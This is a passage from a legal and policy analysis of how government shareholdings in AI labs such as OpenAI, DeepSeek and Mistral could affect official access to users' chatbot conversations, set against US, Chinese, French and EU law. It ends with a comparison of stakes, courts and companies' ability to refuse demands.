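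Information rights could give the government statistics that fall somewhere between a business report and the results of a search. Suppose OpenAI's agreement promised the government regular figures on how people use ChatGPT, and an official asked how many users in each Ohio county had sought advice on organising a strike. The answer would not name anyone, and a count of 4,000 conversations arguably reveals the substance of none of them, so the SCA might not treat it as content. A count of two in a small town, however, could make the users identifiable. If the agreement excluded "user data" without mentioning statistics, it would be unclear whether the government could obtain such counts.

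A veto could keep users' data within reach of a warrant, even though it would not itself give the government any information. If the government could block changes affecting national security, for example, it could stop OpenAI from deleting chats sooner or encrypting them with keys that only users hold. A share in the Foundation's authority over safety and security decisions would likewise be more useful to an intelligence agency than a large block of ordinary stock, because that authority might cover how the company monitors chats and when it calls the police.

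None of these rights gives the government permanent power to appoint most of the board, so OpenAI would remain private under Lebron. But if officials used a board seat to order a search of users' chats, OpenAI would be acting as their agent, and the Fourth Amendment would apply to that search, though not to the company's other work.

### Majority control

If officials ran OpenAI, the first difficulty would be deciding what counted as disclosure. The SCA bans a provider from divulging content to others but lets it look at what is stored on its own system. An FBI agent who reads Dana's chat in an FBI office has received it from OpenAI. But if the government made the agent OpenAI's head of security and he read the chat there, he would be an employee using the provider's own access. A court would have good reason to call this a disguised disclosure, especially if he then opened an investigation.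 But the statute treats provider and government as separate, and contains little about someone who works for both.

Dana would have a better argument here under the Fourth Amendment. An official who reads her chat to find evidence of fraud is acting for the government, whichever office he works in. If courts extend Chatrie to chat logs, he would need a warrant.

The company's routine checks would be harder to classify. In United States v. Heckenkamp (2007), a network administrator at the University of Wisconsin, a state institution, remotely examined a student's computer because it seemed to be attacking the university's mail server. The Ninth Circuit held that he needed no warrant because he was protecting the network, not collecting evidence for the police. A government-controlled OpenAI could probably defend checks for stolen accounts and attacks on its servers in the same way. Checks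 meant to find criminals and report them would look much more like the hospital drug tests that the Supreme Court rejected in Ferguson.

Treating OpenAI as part of the government would also cause trouble for prosecutors. The police can now look at whatever an OpenAI reviewer has already seen, because the reviewer is a private party. If the reviewer worked for the government, prosecutors could not rely on a private search, and defendants could challenge the evidence behind the company's child-abuse reports. Prosecutors would have a strong reason to argue that the company was still private, even if the government owned most of it.

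The Privacy Act would add duties that don't suit a chatbot company. OpenAI would have to publish descriptions of its record systems and let people see and correct records about themselves. It could keep only information relevant and necessary to a lawful purpose of the agency. With some exceptions, it could not keep records of how anyone exercises First Amendment rights. Dana might be taken to have authorised a record of her own politics by typing about them, but she could hardly authorise a record of her boss's churchgoing. A company that stores whatever people choose to write could not easily obey that rule, so Congress would probably exempt it from some or all of the Act.

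The Privacy Act lets one agency give records to another for law enforcement without a judge's approval, as long as the head of the requesting agency asks in writing and specifies what is wanted. The SCA would still block the disclosure of content, but Congress could change that too if it wrote special rules for a state-controlled lab. The Privacy Act would not help Elif, the Turkish shipping agent, because it protects only U.S. citizens and permanent residents.

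### More rights, and no company to assert them

Majority control could give Dana a constitutional claim against OpenAI's own searches, which she doesn't have today. It would also remove the party best able to use such a claim. OpenAI now receives the government's demand for chats, knows which user it concerns and can ask a judge to narrow it. Under government control, its executives would owe their jobs to the same administration that wanted the chats. The Justice Department also conducts most litigation for federal agencies, so the lawyers defending Dana's privacy could be colleagues of the ones seeking her conversation, unless Congress let OpenAI use its own lawyers, as it has for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company.

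Dana could raise the claim herself if prosecutors used the chat against her, but she might never find out if they used it only to decide whom to question next. Courts do not let people sue federal agencies for damages directly under the Constitution, and the SCA lets people sue the United States only for wilful violations.

The Post Office is the best historical test of whether constitutional rights are enough to protect private messages the government holds. It was a government department for most of American history, and it carried the country's private letters. In Ex parte Jackson (1878), the Supreme Court held that officials need a warrant to open sealed mail, just as they would to search the sender's home for it. So letters had legal protection even though the state carried them, and that protection was clearer than that of telegrams, which private companies carried.

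The Church Committee found that the CIA opened more than 200,000 letters in New York without warrants between 1953 and 1973. The CIA at first told postal officials that it only wanted to look at the envelopes. The Post Office had clear legal grounds to refuse, but its customers didn't know enough to complain. The project ended after William Cotter, the chief postal inspector, pressed the CIA to get higher-level approval or stop. Cotter had once worked for the CIA and already knew about the openings when he became chief inspector in 1969.

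Private ownership doesn't guarantee protection either, since the telegraph companies handed over telegrams during much of the same period. The comparison suggests that a right against the carrier protects people only if someone inside or outside it checks what officials do. A private OpenAI has some commercial reason to check, but a state-controlled one would need an inspector or a court with the power to do so. Neither the 5% plan nor Sanders's bill, as described in the press, appears to provide one.

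### A regulator with shares in the company

Even a smaller stake could affect how OpenAI responds to government demands for users' conversations. Its lawyers decide every week whether to accept a doubtful demand, ask the agency to narrow it, or go to court. Complying is already the easy option, and a federal shareholding would give executives another reason to choose it, even without instructions from the government. Outsiders would be unable to tell whether the company complied because of the shareholding or out of ordinary caution.

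A stake would also change the government's incentives. Axios pointed out that the government would have a vested interest in decisions about limiting the release of OpenAI's models. The same is true of privacy enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that break their promises to users. If OpenAI kept chats it had promised to delete and used them to build a better product, a strict penalty would reduce the value of shares that were supposed to pay dividends to the public. The White House might take that loss into account even if the commission's staff ignored it.

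As a shareholder, the government would also have a reason to protect users. People deleted the ChatGPT app in unusual numbers after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, and a scandal over federal access to chats could be much worse for the company. If such a scandal took 10% off OpenAI's March valuation, the government's 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. That risk should discourage officials who care about the fund from asking for anything that would look bad in public. It is less likely to discourage an intelligence agency, which doesn't benefit from the dividends and expects its requests to stay secret.

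### Does 5% add anything?

Sceptics can reply that the government already has all the influence over OpenAI it could want. In late June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval. Altman later said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks. The government also used export controls to force Anthropic to disable two models for most of June. It owned no shares in either company at the time. On this view, a 5% stake with no vote would give the government very little influence compared with its existing power to stop a product launch.

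This reply is mostly right about the 5% plan. If OpenAI's executives would hand over chats to please the government, they already have enough reason to, and the SCA forbids it with or without the stake. The terms of the Intel deal also suggest that the administration is willing to accept a formally passive role.

The argument is less convincing over the long term. A dispute about a model ends when the model is released, and an administration that threatens companies eventually leaves office, but the government would still own its shares. The shares would also give officials an innocent reason for regular private contact with the company. Altman's plan would include every leading American lab. Someone who distrusted a partly government-owned OpenAI could now switch to Claude or Gemini, but if the government also held 5% of Anthropic and Google, the remaining choices would be smaller providers,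 foreign ones, or a model running on the user's own computer.

The stake could also grow. Intel's deal included an option on more shares, and if OpenAI ran short of money, a government that already owned part of it would be an obvious candidate to rescue it. Some industry sources told the Washington Examiner that they thought this was Altman's purpose. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government came to own 60% of General Motors and 92% of the insurer AIG, according to CFR, and sold its last shares in both within about five years. Under the reasoning in Herron, OpenAI might remain private under the Constitution even after a rescue on that scale, provided that everyone described it as temporary. Users would then lack the constitutional claims they are supposed to have against a government-run provider.

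### Terms that could protect users

OpenAI has not filed to trade its shares on terms that would settle any of this, and it will not go public in 2026, according to Fortune. There is still time to write protections into a deal. Useful ones would include:

- **No user data for the shareholder.** The agreement would exclude chats, account records and statistics detailed enough to point to small groups.
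- **No say over privacy decisions.** The government would have no veto or vote on retention, encryption, monitoring or reports to the police.
- **A separate holder.** An independent trustee would hold and vote the shares, and could not discuss users with agencies that investigate people or approve AI models.
- **A warrant for content.** OpenAI would promise to require one from every federal agency, apart from emergencies, and could not lower that standard while the government owned shares.
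- **A record of contacts.** Both sides would log any informal request about users' data, and an inspector outside the administration would read the log.
- **A limit on growth.** The government could not buy more shares or take a board seat without a new law.

The third and fifth terms matter most for a passive stake, because its main danger is conversations that leave no record. The first two matter more if the government gets a board seat. A ban on voting would do little by itself, as Lutnick's calls on Intel's behalf show.

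A contract has a serious weakness: the government and OpenAI could agree to change it. Dana would have no say and might not hear about the change. The contract could name users as beneficiaries with a right to sue, but she would still have to discover a breach. If Congress has to authorise the stake, it could put the same terms in the statute, where the two parties could not waive them. Congress could also require the government to get a warrant for chats, whoever owns the company that stores them.

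## Labs tied to other governments

The Chinese state's known shareholdings in DeepSeek, a chatbot company in Hangzhou, probably total less than the 5% stake the Trump administration discussed taking in OpenAI. Yet Chinese security agencies have much broader legal power over DeepSeek than the FBI has over OpenAI. Mistral, the Paris company that makes the assistant Le Chat, also has a state investor and works for the French armed forces. But French officials who want its users' chats face independent checks.

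### Where DeepSeek stores chats

If Dana had typed her question about the false invoices into DeepSeek, it would have gone directly to China. DeepSeek (2026) tells users in its privacy policy that it will "directly collect, process and store" their data there. It keeps what they type for as long as they have an account, although they can delete their chat history. It may share the data with law enforcement and other public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary for certain purposes.

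OpenAI reserves similar rights in its policy, but if the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers chatbots, it limits how OpenAI can exercise those rights. Chinese privacy law lets a company disclose data without the user's consent when another law requires it, so users' protection depends on how much disclosure those other laws require.

DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download. Christakis points out in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that a business can run one on its own servers without sending prompts to China. The risk to chat logs comes from DeepSeek's app and website.

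### Two readings of Article 7

Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets. Intelligence agencies can require this help from any organisation or citizen, according to a summary by China Justice Observer, a legal information site.

Murray Scot Tanner gave the broad reading in Lawfare in 2017. The law defines intelligence work so broadly that it can serve almost any national interest, including economic development. Officials can detain or punish people who "obstruct" this work, but the law does not distinguish obstruction from simply failing to help. On this reading, an officer interested in a shipping line could ask DeepSeek for Elif's chats, and the company would have to hand them over and tell nobody.

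On the narrow reading, Article 7 states a general duty, and an officer needs a specific legal power before demanding anything. This reading relies on the words "in accordance with the law". Lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, working for the telecoms manufacturer Huawei, told American regulators in 2018 that Chinese law did not let officials order a company to spy through its products.

China's Data Security Law gives this reading some support. A clause in the draft required police and national security agencies to go through "strict approval procedures" to get data. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law* suggested that this could be a step towards limiting the intelligence law. The final 2021 law kept the clause, but it does not require a judge's approval, and it obliges companies to cooperate.

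American officials sometimes overstate what these laws require. China's Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to give security agencies "technical support and assistance", but the US government's counterintelligence centre described it as requiring data stored in the country to be accessible to the intelligence services (NCSC, 2023). A duty to help on request does not require a permanent connection to DeepSeek's servers.

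The narrow reading fits the text better, but it may not help users much. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied to Huawei's lawyers that the limits they described meant little if nobody could enforce them against the government. The Communist Party directs China's courts, and no Chinese company is known to have publicly challenged an intelligence demand. Yahoo lost its case against the US government in 2008, but the judges who heard it could have ruled the other way.

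China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without the Chinese government's approval. Federal agents investigating Dana's employer would therefore find it harder to get her chat from DeepSeek than from OpenAI, though they could still look for it on her phone. Chinese intelligence has no obvious interest in a bookkeeper in Ohio, but a Chinese dissident living there would have much more to fear from DeepSeek than from OpenAI.

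### What is known about DeepSeek's state ties

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company. When it first took outside money, he supplied about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The state chip fund that had been expected to lead that round did not lead it. A national AI investment fund took 0.28% of DeepSeek, and several state banks held shares indirectly through another fund (Securities Times, 2026, *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股*).

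The state's share grew in the autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that the second round included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported that the investors pooled their money in a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, supplied about 7.7% of that money, which works out to roughly 1.3% of DeepSeek. An entity under the state-controlled broker Citic Securities holds about the same share, and China Telecom holds less. With the national AI fund, these holdings come to a little over 4% at most, though the private funds in the partnership may also include state money.

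In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and giving user information to Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The official offered no public evidence. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that a Canadian security company had found code in DeepSeek's login page that could send some data to China Mobile, but the researchers saw no such transfer in their tests. China Mobile's later investment doesn't show that one took place.

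No public evidence shows that Chinese intelligence has obtained a particular foreign user's chats from DeepSeek. This is only mildly reassuring, because Article 7 would require the company to keep such access secret, and Christakis found that DeepSeek had disclosed nothing about possible access by the authorities. The best-documented exposure came from an ordinary security lapse. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million lines of chat histories and other secrets.

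The Chinese state also has power over DeepSeek as its regulator. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials were investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese lab, over data that may have reached Anthropic. This suggests that the government treats DeepSeek as a company it supervises rather than as one of its own departments. But a lab under investigation has good reason to agree to officials' other requests.

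### What European regulators have done

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 to ask what data it collected and whether it stored that data in China. DeepSeek replied that it had removed its app from Italian stores and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. The Garante found that Italians could still use the website, and on 30 January it banned the company from processing their data.

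*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that regulators in a dozen other European countries followed with inquiries. The board that coordinates the EU's regulators widened its ChatGPT task force to cover other AI companies. Lithuania's regulator, the SDPI, advised caution because institutions in other countries might gain access to users' data. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the DeepSeek app as illegal content, and both declined.

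Part of the legal difficulty is that regulators have relied on EU rules about "transfers", which restrict European companies that send personal data to countries with weaker protection. DeepSeek's users send their words directly to China, with no European company in between, so Christakis argues that the transfer rules do not apply. DeepSeek must still meet other EU requirements, including one to keep data secure. It is hard to see how it could do so while Chinese agencies can demand the data, but a regulator that orders DeepSeek to refuse those demands is asking it to break Chinese law.

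DeepSeek appointed an EU representative in May 2025, after the Greek regulator took enforcement action, and it now lets Europeans opt out of having their chats used for training. It was quicker to cooperate in South Korea, where it suspended its service, stopped sending data to the Beijing company Volcano Engine, and resumed service within ten weeks. But it has not offered to store Europeans' chats outside China. The Italian ban was still in force a year after it began.

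### Mistral and French access rules

Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, has invested in several of Mistral's funding rounds. It is a minor shareholder compared with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the military access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. Like the Pentagon's contracts, the agreement covers the use of models, not access to the public's conversations with Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat.

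French investigators in an ordinary criminal case can order a company to hand over records. A judge must authorise some of the more intrusive methods, such as secret remote access to stored correspondence in organised-crime cases. It is unclear whether a chatbot conversation counts as correspondence. Prosecutors, who answer to the justice minister, can approve many of the simpler demands themselves, but courts have limited this power. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve access to telephone traffic and location data. France's highest criminal court applied the ruling to French prosecutors in 2022.

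The French prime minister, rather than a judge, authorises surveillance by the intelligence agencies, after hearing from an independent commission, the CNCTR. If the prime minister approves a request that the commission opposed, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, must normally rule before the surveillance can start. The permitted purposes include protecting major economic and scientific interests, so Elif's chats about a shipping line might qualify. The French system offers weaker protection than Title I of FISA gives Americans, but arguably stronger protection than Section 702 gives Elif, because the commission considers individual requests while the American court approves only the general rules.

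### The EU's orders for electronic evidence

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has let a judge in one EU country send an order for a user's data directly to a company in another. A judge in Munich investigating a fraud, for example, can order Mistral in Paris to produce a suspect's conversations with Le Chat. Mistral has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. Orders for content generally require an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and fraud in Germany qualifies. Prosecutors can order basic subscriber data themselves, for any offence.

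The judge must also notify a French authority, which can refuse the order on limited grounds such as a manifest breach of fundamental rights. The judge doesn't have to do this if the suspect lives in Germany and the crime took place there, so Mistral might be the only party outside Germany to see the order. Mistral can object for a few reasons, but it risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if it wrongly refuses.

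The regulation may not cover chatbots. It applies to communication services, to online services that let users communicate with each other, and to services that store or process data for users if storage is "a defining component" of what they offer. Mistral could argue that people use Le Chat for answers and that the saved history is an extra. Investigators could reply that storage is central to a service that keeps files, memories and years of conversations. Their argument is stronger for a user who returns to old chats than for one who turned the history off. The regulation would more easily cover an assistant that lets several people join one conversation.

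The regulation also applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans, so the Munich judge could send a similar order to OpenAI or DeepSeek. OpenAI could object that the SCA bars it from giving content to foreign authorities, and a German court would have to weigh the conflict. DeepSeek could cite China's ban on unapproved disclosure. A fine might persuade a company with European assets to comply, but DeepSeek has shown in Italy that it can do without the market.

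### Gulf funds in American labs

Gulf governments own parts of the leading American labs. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. None of these investors is known to have a right to users' data, and the SCA's ban on disclosing content would cover disclosure to them as it does to any other shareholder.

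The SCA limits the sharing of non-content data only with American government bodies, so it would let OpenAI give MGX, a foreign government's fund, a list of users' names and login times that it could not give a federal fund. The US government could prevent this through the committee that screens foreign investments, which can examine a minority stake if it gives the investor a board seat or a say over sensitive personal data. The Justice Department's restrictions on bulk data transfers would not help, because they cover countries such as China and Russia but no Gulf state.

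A government can also get particular people's data without owning shares in the company that holds it. Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees, one of whom looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015 and later fled the United States. An American jury convicted the other of acting as a Saudi agent in 2022. The location of servers matters too. OpenAI is working with an Abu Dhabi company on a large data centre there, and if it kept chats on those machines, Emirati officials could demand them from whoever ran the data centre.

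### Does state ownership change what telephone companies do?

The most relevant research is on internet access in Africa. In *Blocking the Bottleneck*, Freyburg and Garbe (2018) examined 33 presidential and parliamentary elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. They recorded whether the government shut down the internet around each election and who owned most of the shares in the country's internet providers. Governments shut down the internet around almost a third of the elections, and were more likely to do so where the state was the majority owner.

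Freyburg and Garbe attribute this to the government's relationship with the companies. A government can rarely cut off people's internet access without providers. It can replace the managers of a state-owned provider, but a private one loses revenue every hour it is offline and may have foreign shareholders who object.

The study is small, and it compares ownership with shutdowns without controlling for other differences between the countries. Authoritarian governments may be more likely both to keep telephone companies state-owned and to shut down the internet. Private ownership also doesn't always prevent shutdowns. In January 2011 Vodafone's Egyptian business, majority-owned by its British parent, cut its service when the government ordered it to, and said that Egyptian law left it no choice. Freyburg and Garbe have since worked with Véronique Wavre to publish a much larger dataset on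 the ownership of African internet providers from 2000 to 2019, which allows researchers to follow the same country as its providers change owners.

Freyburg and Garbe measured shutdowns, not surveillance, and ownership could affect surveillance less. Even a private company has little reason to resist handing over a chat log, because doing so costs almost nothing and usually stays secret, whereas a shutdown loses the company money and everyone notices it.

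There seems to be no comparable study of surveillance, but two Nordic companies provide some evidence. In 2012 Swedish television reported that subsidiaries of TeliaSonera had given security services in Belarus, Uzbekistan and other countries direct access to their networks. Sweden and Finland together owned about half of TeliaSonera. Telenor, just over half owned by Norway, ran a mobile network in Myanmar when the army seized power in 2021. It said it was selling the business because the junta was pressing it to activate interception equipment, and it has acknowledged handing over some customer data because refusing would have endangered its staff. In each case, the governments that got access to the company's networks or data were not its state shareholders.

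### Stakes, courts and the right to refuse

These cases separate three things that are easy to run together when people worry about a government-owned lab.

| Company | Government's known share | Who can check a demand | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Little over 4% at most | Chinese officials | Probably nothing in court |
| Mistral | Small minority stake through Bpifrance | Judges or prosecutors in criminal cases; an independent commission for intelligence | Object on limited legal grounds |
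| OpenAI under the 5% plan | 5% | A judge for a warrant; a secret court for surveillance rules | Ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand |
| Telenor in Myanmar, 2021 | None held by Myanmar; majority held by Norway | Nobody independent of the junta | Comply or leave |

The size of a government's stake in a company matters less to users' privacy than whether an independent body has to approve a demand for their chats and whether the company can challenge it. Article 7 would still apply to DeepSeek if China sold all its shares in the company, so Elif's chats would be no safer. Similarly, France could buy half of Mistral without changing the conditions the Munich judge has to meet or ending the CNCTR's review of the intelligence agencies' requests.

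A government's shares in a company matter more where the company has a real right to refuse its demands, because a shareholder can influence whether the company uses that right. OpenAI can challenge demands in court, and a federal stake could make it less willing to do so. A state stake in DeepSeek would change less, because the company has little ability to resist in the first place.
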